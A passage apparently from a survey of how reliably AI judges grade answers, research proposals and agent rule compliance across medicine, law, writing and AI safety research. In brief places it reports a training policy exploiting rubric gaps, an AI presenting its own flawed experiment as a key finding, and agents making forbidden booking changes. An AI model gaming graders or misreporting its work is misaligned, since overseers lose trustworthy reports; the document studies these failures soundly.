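Suppose reply B also tells her to stop the blood thinner until the headache passes, which could lead to a stroke. No criterion covers this, so B keeps its full marks. The judge has applied the criteria correctly, so more accurate marking would not help. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments showed that a policy in training can learn to exploit such gaps.

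Narrow questions also miss the overall quality of an answer. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven Korean lawyers marked whether answers covered each legal issue and reached the right conclusion on it, but they did not rate the reasoning as a whole. Some rubrics try to capture overall quality by scoring broad qualities, which brings back some of the judgment that narrow criteria were meant to remove. The rubric in *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, has ten dimensions, including the depth of the analysis and the structure of the argument. The researchers convert the total, out of 100 points, to the 18-point scale of German law schools.

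More elaborate grading systems may not be worth the extra effort. RAND compared several grading methods on material that included school essays and biology questions, and one that used a single rubric reduced grading error the most. That method matched or beat human graders in several cases, but those graders were not experts.

### Medicine

OpenAI checked its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' marks on 34 widely applicable criteria, but not on the thousands written for single conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 items, or about two physicians per item. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians.

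*MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with a newer grader, the open model Gemma-4-31B. It scored 0.698, while physicians measured against their colleagues scored 0.672. By this standard, both graders mark these criteria at least as well as a physician.

The two graders still give the same model different scores. Gemma gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI reported using GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench's hard subset. The offset also varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. Even a slight tendency to mark criteria as met can shift the score, because it doesn't cancel out over thousands of criteria as random errors mostly do. A developer who switched to a grader that agrees with physicians almost equally well could mistake the resulting seven to twelve point increase for an improvement in the model.

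The physicians marked answers from 2025 or earlier, so this check, like other benchmarks with fixed answers, can't show whether a grader would catch a current model's mistakes.

### Law and finance

Some AI judges apply a rubric about as consistently as experts do. On 101 of the law and finance tasks in *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judges marked the same answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cohen's kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts. In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.589.

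The best evidence on whether the rubric captures what experts value comes from JudgmentBench, which *SoK* (2026) includes in its survey of legal grading. Attorneys and GPT-5.4 each assessed answers that the researchers had constructed at three levels of quality, once with a rubric and once by comparing answers in pairs. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | With a rubric | Comparing pairs |
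|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

When both use the rubric, GPT-5.4 appears to judge slightly better than the attorneys. But the attorneys could rank the answers very well when they compared them directly, so scoring with the rubric lost most of what they knew. Their score of 0.91 for direct comparison may be inflated because it was measured against attorneys' own orderings, but that would not explain why they did so badly with the rubric. The rubrics came from an existing commercial benchmark, and better ones might lose less. Still, a study that reports only agreement on criteria could miss a failure this large.

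Other legal studies in the survey fall between these extremes. On answers to Greek bar exam questions, a judge ranked AI systems about as well as a human annotator (0.86 and 0.85 on a measure of pairwise ranking). Ranking whole systems is easier than grading single answers because errors average out. On Korean bar exam essays, a judge's scores correlated with attorneys' scores at about 0.8, and at 0.7 on hard questions. Attorneys' scores correlated with each other at 0.93, but that figure covers only easy questions, so it can't be used to determine how much of the drop on hard questions is due to the judge.

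### GDPval and Epoch's staff tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the finished products without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader for the 220 public tasks.

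The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI recommends against treating the grader as a full substitute for experts. The work it compared was often close in quality. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional on 47.6% of tasks. Experts weighed style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, which leaves more room for reasonable disagreement.

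Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has set a stricter test with work from its own staff. Epoch asks whether a model's work would be acceptable from an employee, rather than which of two products is better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met this standard.

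In the previous month's round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each had about the same context as a new employee, one attempt per task, and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the rubric's points. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

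One of the mistakes would be hard for a judge to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce), and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge marking whether the report states a clear finding and supports it with data might well pass it, because rejecting the finding requires checking where the data came from.

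Under Epoch's standard, accepted errors also matter more as policies improve. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 10% of failed criteria as met, and its mistakes are independent. Work from a weaker policy that fails seven criteria would get a perfect score about once in ten million times, while work from a better policy that fails only one would get a perfect score 10% of the time.

### Planted flaws in three fields

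A benchmark can avoid relying on experts' opinions by planting a known flaw. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about machine learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. In each pair, the assistant in one conversation makes a single mistake, such as contradicting itself or inventing an answer that is not in the document. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the faulty turn and names the type of flaw.

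The researchers rated 21 judges and 652 pairs on one scale, using ratings like those in chess. A judge rated 400 points above a pair has a 91% chance of judging that pair correctly. The last row of the table is the plain average of the published ratings.

| Judge | Machine learning | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1992 | 1910 | 1933 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1854 | 1852 | 1850 |
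| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1755 | 1707 | 1624 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1523 | 1587 | 1395 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 842 | 911 | 805 |
| Average of 21 judges | 1456 | 1493 | 1413 |

Finance was the weakest field for most of the middling judges, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the numerical reasoning that company filings require. The differences between fields are much smaller than those between judges. The margins of error for a single judge in one field range from about 60 to 156 points, so only the overall pattern is informative.

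Judges caught invented answers and needless refusals most easily. They had the most trouble when the assistant guessed what the user meant when it should have asked, and when it buried a correct answer in a confusing response. A judge can check an invented figure against the source document, but nothing in the document shows that a question was ambiguous.

The model that wrote the conversations had an advantage as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, it rose from 11th place to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. Four rewrites of the prompt did not raise Opus 4.7 to the level of the older Opus 4.6, so a developer with a weak judge may do better to replace it than to keep rewriting its prompt.

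### Creative writing

Stories have no correct answer, so the only ground truth is what readers prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preferences from Reddit, where users vote on stories written by other users. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, which the researchers filtered to reduce biases in the voting. The best general-purpose LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73% of the pairs. Preference models trained on about 44,000 other pairs from the same source reached 78%, whether or not they gave their verdict in words.

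Much of AI judges' apparent literary judgment may depend on other signs of quality. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres. Each pair is similar in length, factual accuracy and objective correctness, so a judge can't succeed by choosing the longer text or the one with fewer errors. Standard preference models averaged 52.7% accuracy and LLM judges 53.9%, barely better than guessing. A preference model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8%.

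The fall from the 70s to the 50s fits the results from RM-Bench, where preference models did far worse once style no longer favoured the right answer. But it is only a rough measure of how much judges rely on surface cues, because the benchmarks behind the two figures use different texts, readers and judges. Preference models with 27 billion parameters did no better on WritingPreferenceBench than those with 8 billion.

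These tests come from 2025, and newer judges may score higher. A high score would still be hard to interpret, because readers who vote on Reddit stories have particular tastes, and a model trained on their votes will predict those tastes better than it predicts other readers' tastes.

### How much of the shortfall is disagreement between experts?

If experts disagree, even a perfect judge can't agree with all of them, so part of a low score is noise in the labels. The size of that part depends on how often the experts agree, and a simple model gives an estimate. Suppose every comparison has a right verdict, each expert reaches it with probability q, and the experts' mistakes are independent. If A is the rate at which two experts agree, then

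A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

A perfect judge would agree with an expert with probability q, which is higher than A. If the actual judge agrees with experts at rate a, its true accuracy j is given by

2j − 1 = (2a − 1) / √(2A − 1).

In GDPval, experts agree with each other 71% of the time (A), so each expert would be right about 82% of the time. The grader agrees with the experts 66% of the time, which implies that it is right about 75% of the time. Its agreement rate is 34 points short of 100%, with about 18 points due to noise in the experts' judgments and 16 to the grader's own mistakes. The usual comparison of 66% with 71% understates the grader's weakness, because a perfect judge would agree with the experts about 82% of the time.

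The independence assumption overstates the grader's accuracy. OpenAI trained the grader to imitate experts, so it has probably learned some of their shared mistakes, and each of these counts as agreement. The statistical model also fails when a choice is purely a matter of taste, because there is no right verdict.

In medicine, under the same model, a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as one physician. Noise can account for the whole difference between the judge's marks and a physician's. But the data can't show how often both are wrong, and about two physicians per item are too few to give a reliable majority. The rubric marks in *PRBench* don't answer this question for law and finance either.

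Experts disagree less on narrower tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), people and 54 models compared short factual answers with a reference answer. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and the best models reached about 0.81. Much of the disagreement in professional work therefore probably comes from how open-ended the tasks are, rather than from careless marking.

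Law is the field where disagreement among experts explains the least of AI judges' shortfall, at least when the task is to compare whole answers. The attorneys in JudgmentBench ranked answers too consistently for noise to explain why GPT-5.4 reached only 0.38 as a judge, which means the model missed something the attorneys saw.

In *RankJudge*, unreliable labels are concentrated in the hardest pairs. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels. Eleven of these involved a missing request for clarification, one of the two flaws that judges found hardest to detect. Only about 23 of the 120 pairs should have had that flaw, so nearly half of those labels may have been doubtful. Some of the judges' apparent weakness on this flaw therefore comes from faulty labels. Muddled answers, the other hard flaw, account for only one of the 17, so the judges' trouble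 with them is more likely to be real, although the sample contained few such pairs. The researchers did the checking themselves, without specialists in medicine or finance.

The better judges' scores reached 82% on WritingPreferenceBench, which would be impossible if readers' choices were close to random, so noise can't be the main reason that most judges scored about 53%. The gap on LitBench is smaller, but the trained preference models still found a pattern in readers' votes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed. Some judges scored as low as 18% in a single genre. Random noise in the labels pulls accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so unless that genre had very few pairs, those judges consistently preferred what readers disliked.

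## Research proposals and scientific judgement

Judging a research proposal means predicting the value of experiments that nobody has run. The best early guide is usually the opinion of experienced researchers, who often disagree. This is now a practical problem in AI safety because AI companies' main plan for aligning future systems is to have AI speed up safety research (frmsaul, 2026, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*). Models can already write far more proposals than anyone could carry out, so a person or an AI judge has to choose among them.

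### How TASTE works

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired each proposal. The team added some questions of its own and ended up with 45, such as how to anticipate attacks that no existing test covers.

Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. A grader, also based on Opus 4.6, cut these to 20, and a Claude agent picked three, favouring proposals that resembled the human ones. After a last round of AI rewriting and selection, there were 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words each.

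This filtering probably makes the test harder for models. AI judges had already removed the proposals that looked weak to them, so most of the remaining flaws are ones they missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell for a similar reason when Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench from Claude's own answers. The difficulty is realistic, though, because a company that automated its research would also have AI filter the ideas first.

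Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

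### How agreement rose from 53% to 68%

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, because people who have just talked to each other tend to agree. The table shows how often these preferences matched for proposals answering the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
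| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% compares all judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It may have raised agreement among confident judgments, but that increase, from 59% to 68%, is only about one standard error because each figure is based on about 70 comparisons. The clearest difference is between strong and medium confidence after discussion. Discussion may have done more to help researchers recognize which of their opinions they could trust than to bring them into agreement.

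Recordings of the discussions suggest why. In 23% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal or both had found it confusing, which a conversation can fix. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and an hour's discussion is unlikely to settle such differences.

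For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues used only confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. They allowed pairs from different questions, which gave them 166. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

In most of these pairs, the two proposals come from different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label. On the 85 pairs without a tie, the proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues think this is slightly too low, because people use the five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another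 researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate may also be too high, because the team justified its filters by showing that they raised agreement, and then measured human accuracy on the same data.

### What 92 pairs can show

Of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested at maximum reasoning effort, Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and all were within two standard errors of chance. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

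A judge that guesses on 92 independent pairs has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points.

A model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5 is at the upper edge of that range, and testing many models makes a lucky score more likely. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be roughly 40%.

The pairs are not independent, because misjudging one proposal can affect up to ten of them. If the 92 pairs carried as much information as 46 independent ones, the standard error would be 7.4 points, and Fable 5 would be only 1.4 standard errors above chance. An 80% chance of distinguishing a judge with 60% accuracy from one that guesses, at the 5% significance level, would require about 194 independent pairs.

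The evidence that Fable 5 is worse than people is stronger. The gap is 17 points, with a standard error of about seven if we treat the pairs as independent. The benchmark can therefore support the claim that models trailed these researchers, but it can't rank the models or show that Fable 5 has any research judgment. A score below chance is equally hard to interpret unless it is well under 40%.

### Reasoning effort and two biases

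Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. It also rose, from 46% to 58%, when the model scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. But both results use the same 92 pairs, so luck on a few pairs could have contributed to both increases.

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which stops a preference for the first position from directly deciding the result. Even so, the models that shifted most tended to score lower.

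Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Under the rubric, researchers and models were supposed to judge the idea itself, because every proposal answered its question well enough. The question appeared to drive 42% of the models' explanations when both proposals came from the same question, and 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

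This bias can push a judge below chance. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs, compared with about nine expected from random guessing. The 69% is more than three standard errors above chance, so Fable 5 may have better research judgment than its overall score suggests, although checking enough subsets will turn up a high score by chance.

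Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. Their explanations suggest that the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which would not help them judge proposals for anyone else.

### How good are the human labels?

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or only about ten minutes per proposal. A supervisor deciding how to spend four months of someone's time would presumably take longer. The models judged without searching the literature, and even Fable 5 used only a few thousand tokens per pair. The scores therefore don't show how well the researchers or the models would do with a day to read around the subject.

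The human estimate also comes from people who had talked to a colleague, while the models worked alone. This may make the humans look better by comparison, but the estimate included researchers who were not confident on the question, which makes them look worse.

Random errors in the labels probably lowered Fable 5's measured accuracy by only a few points. Under the simple model applied to GDPval in the previous section, 77% agreement means each set of human judgments is right about 87% of the time, so Fable 5's true accuracy would be about 64% instead of 60%. The correction is small because the researchers had already removed the pairs people were unsure about.

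A bigger concern is that two researchers supplied 71% of the benchmark's 92 labels, one providing 38 and the other 27. Others often agreed with them, but ten researchers from two neighbouring organisations could share the same blind spots. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right, and it would take years of results to find out.

### Judging whether a study is sound

Researchers may find it easier to agree on whether a study could answer its own question than on whether the question matters. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tests the narrower skill of judging whether a study could answer its question, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A judge has to notice faults such as an unfair baseline, a metric that doesn't fit the hypothesis, or test data that leaks into training.

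The dataset draws on 35,209 submissions and includes only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness. Papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more were labelled sound, those with 2 or less were labelled unsound, and the rest were dropped. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. A second check compared each extracted claim with the original paper.

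Twelve models judged the proposals under a standard prompt and a strict one, which told them to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong. The balanced accuracies in the table follow from the two published rates.

| Judge | Unsound rejected, standard | Sound accepted, standard | Balanced accuracy, standard | Unsound rejected, strict | Sound accepted, strict | Balanced accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
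| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 62.7% | 72.2% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 61.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 99.4% | 50.7% | 39.3% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| Mean of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

Under the standard prompt, the average judge approved 74% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt cut that to 20%, but the judges then rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound ones. Balanced accuracy hardly changed on average, so the strict prompt mostly made judges harsher, not better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. It did help some models. Opus 4.6 did about as well under the strict prompt as GPT-5.4 did under the standard one, but GPT-5.4 rejected everything under the strict prompt. A developer would need labelled proposals to find a suitable prompt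 for each judge, and would have to repeat the search after replacing the judge.

Whether it is worse to accept an unsound proposal or reject a sound one depends on the laboratory. In this collection, 58% of proposals are sound. Filtering with the average judge raises that share to 63% under the standard prompt and 72% under the strict one. If ideas are easy to generate and experiments are expensive, as they would be for an AI system that writes thousands of proposals, losing most of the sound ones may be acceptable.

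The ICLR labels are flawed because reviewers read the whole paper, and some may have marked it down for problems that only the results revealed. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The AI judges approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound, down from 74% with the reviewers' labels. The drop suggests that the reviewers' labels somewhat exaggerated the judges' leniency, but most of it remains. Only one researcher labelled each proposal, so the labels don't show how often two experts would agree, and there is no human score to compare with the models'.

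SoundnessBench is also relevant to the objection that the models in TASTE could not search, because Ho and colleagues tested a judge that looks up related papers and found it too generous as well. Searching might help more with judging novelty, since unfamiliarity with earlier work caused 9% of the disagreements among TASTE's researchers.

### Letting later events decide

Some tests measure AI judgements against later outcomes, such as how many citations a paper gathers each month, instead of expert opinion. In a small test in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read the core ideas of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and compared them in pairs. Their rankings poorly predicted which papers had gathered citations fastest. No human attempted the task, so the result doesn't show that people would do better. Citations also depend on fame, timing and fashion,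 which a judge can't determine from a paper's core ideas.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write research proposals, not how well they judge them. Six models worked from a 2025 snapshot of the literature, and the paper compares more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers in both the literature they cited and the ideas they stated. This measure rewards a model for predicting what people will publish, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

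### What a numerical target changes

AI systems do much better at research when they can measure progress. In August 2026, the same month as TASTE, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

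This doesn't contradict TASTE, because an agent with a score to improve can test ideas instead of judging them in advance. Suppose one idea in ten works and the agent can't tell which. If it has to commit to a single idea, it succeeds 10% of the time, but if it can test 20 and keep the best, it finds at least one that works 88% of the time.

However, agents with a target do more than try ideas at random. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming, so no model can gain an advantage by writing better code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

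The measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that reaches an expert's score with half the expert's computing. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing as the best expert attempt on each task. This was a demanding standard because at least two experts tried every task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5's lead could be small.

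How fast models are improving at this depends on the measure. Their compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have not accelerated similarly. This may be because progress slows late in a run. If an expert needs many hours to gain the last few points, a model that scores slightly higher will appear to have saved a lot of compute.

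TASTE and TasteVal also cover different stages of research. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a way to score solutions. The researchers who labelled TASTE had to consider whether a problem was worth solving, with no results to guide them. frmsaul calls tasks with a measurable score "number-go-up" tasks, and argues that they suit even AI systems that people don't trust, because anyone can check the result. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

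*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar division in political science. It compares AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Published papers are a hard standard for choosing questions because a researcher will have dropped many weaker ideas before publishing.

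## Judging whether a model broke the rules

To judge conduct, the judge reads a set of written rules along with a reply, or a record of what an agent did, and decides whether it broke any of them. Unlike the validity of a proof, the correct verdict depends on what the rules say and how they apply. For example, a reply about a child's sleep medicine breaks a rule only if the rules forbid medical advice and the reply counts as advice. The ground truth is therefore a reading of the rules, usually by people. Papers on this task often call the written rules a "policy". Here, "rules" means the document, and "agent" or "answering model" means the model being judged.

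Agreement between people on whether a model broke a rule varies widely. In *PROBE* (2026), two annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether tool-using agents had broken four rules. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people judge 120 customer-service conversations against an airline's or a shop's rules. They agreed on compliance in 65% of cases. After a meeting to settle the criteria, they agreed in 74%, with a kappa of only 0.31. Shortening a rule can change its meaning. *BMMS* (2026) describes tests built on rules that had lost an exemption, so a model that correctly used the exemption was counted as breaking the rule.

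### Too strict and too lenient

The judge in *PROBE* flagged 77% of 207 cases as violations, while people flagged 20%. It wrongly flagged 121 cases and missed four violations. That works out to catching about 90% of violations and accepting 27% of compliant cases, for a balanced accuracy of 59%. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports the opposite error. A committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 found one of the five violations that people had identified in 30 agent runs. Five violations are too few to estimate a rate, but these models were among the strongest available.

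The same model can make either error, depending on what it reads. Im's conversations include 11 in which the agent broke the rules by changing a booking or an order, and 55 in which the annotators found nothing wrong.

| Judge | Forbidden changes detected (of 11) | Correct conversations accepted (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without the rules | 2 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1, with the rules | 1 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the rules | 5 | 44 |
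| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the rules | 11 | 15 |
| Mechanical check | 11 | 53 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the rules made it much stricter but hardly more discerning, since the mean of its two rates only rose from 63% to 64%. The mechanical check only tests whether the database changed if and only if the request called for a change. Someone has to specify in advance whether the request calls for one, and the check can't detect a change with the wrong content. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data.

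Judges do better on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an LLM judge decided whether each reply showed one named fault. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement between people. But changing the judge can still change the measured violation rate. On the same 40 test cases in *BMMS*, three judges found that GPT-4o broke hard rules in 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5% of cases.

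### Changing the wording of the rules

RAND's harness tested judges on yes-or-no safety labels by altering the text they judged. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, left the agents' records alone and altered the rules. They propose three principles for a judge that labels conduct safe or unsafe:

- Rewriting the rules without changing their meaning should not change the verdict.
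- Making the rules stricter or more lenient should change verdicts in the expected direction.
- Any remaining instability should fall on cases where people also disagree.

Three kinds of rewrite kept the meaning of the rules. One changed sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. Another replaced words with synonyms, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from". The third moved exceptions from the clauses they qualify to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six features of the rules, including their scope and exceptions. Two other kinds of rewrite shifted the emphasis, for example by weakening "must not" to "should avoid".

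A judge may also change its mind when nothing has changed, so Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and calculated

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun.

The two middle columns of the table give this excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Changed on identical rerun | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, moved exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient rules |
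|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were most affected by moving the exceptions, while Gemini 3 Flash was most affected by rearranging the sentences (10.4 points). In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted health information, conduct that human labelers considered safe. With the original rules, DeepSeek also called it safe in all three runs, and it did so again after the sentences were rearranged. When synonyms were swapped in or the exceptions were moved, DeepSeek called the conduct unsafe because the agent had not checked that it had permission.

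Weng and colleagues' figures show that judges respond to what the rules mean, with a smaller additional effect from wording. Going from strict to lenient rules changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes were in the expected direction. Moving the exceptions added at most nine points. These results don't support the study's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes in the rules.

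GPT-5.6 Sol, the frontier judge, showed no sensitivity to equivalent wording. Its overall score was still a middling 0.54 out of 1, because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. About half of the cases were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so the figure would be about 30% if the changes were random. The result suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol changes its verdict as often on clear cases as on ambiguous ones, which is a fault, but it isn't evidence that the wording caused the changes.

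A judge that does well with one set of rules may not do well with another. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges in the main test but the most sensitive with a second set of rules, where its excess was 6.1 points. Both sets were short, whereas companies' own rules can contain dozens of provisions.

### Judging many rules at once

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested judges on a simplified list of 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one case, an exhausted parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants no lecture about consulting doctors. The AI replies that melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gives a typical dose, and says that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks.

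Claude Haiku 5.5 first judged this reply against a single rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", and found a violation because the reply gave specific doses and a personal recommendation for a child. When it judged the reply against all 57 rules, it again noticed the problem, and noted that the reply didn't suggest asking a paediatrician, but decided there were no major violations.

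The researchers ran six judges on 500 conversations. They called a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict when given a set of rules together differed from the most severe verdict it gave when given each rule alone. With two rules, judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 rules, in 40% to 80%.

When judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others, so the problem was not in how they combined verdicts. They read individual rules differently when they saw the full set. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set than when judged alone, and the rate was nearly always lower. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules such as "Be warm", but some involved serious harm. When GPT-OSS-120B saw only the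 rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it objected to a reply that told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. When it saw all the rules, it passed the same reply.

Inconsistency may grow with the number of rules partly because false alarms add up, as they do for verifiers that check every step of a long solution. If a judge that sees one rule at a time raises a false alarm on 2% of them, independently, a reply that breaks no rules has a 4% chance of at least one false alarm with two rules and a 68% chance with 57. Inconsistency would rise steeply even if the verdict on the whole set were always right. Liao and colleagues compared judges only with themselves, without human labels, so their results show that the judges contradict themselves but not which verdict is correct.

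*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids the arithmetic problem by following the score for one criterion at a time. Qwen3-32B graded answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion. Compared with judging each criterion separately, its score for a criterion changed by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two together and 0.36 points when it judged eight. Interference therefore grew with the number of criteria, at least for this judge. Larger judges were more consistent on medical questions but not on scientific ones.

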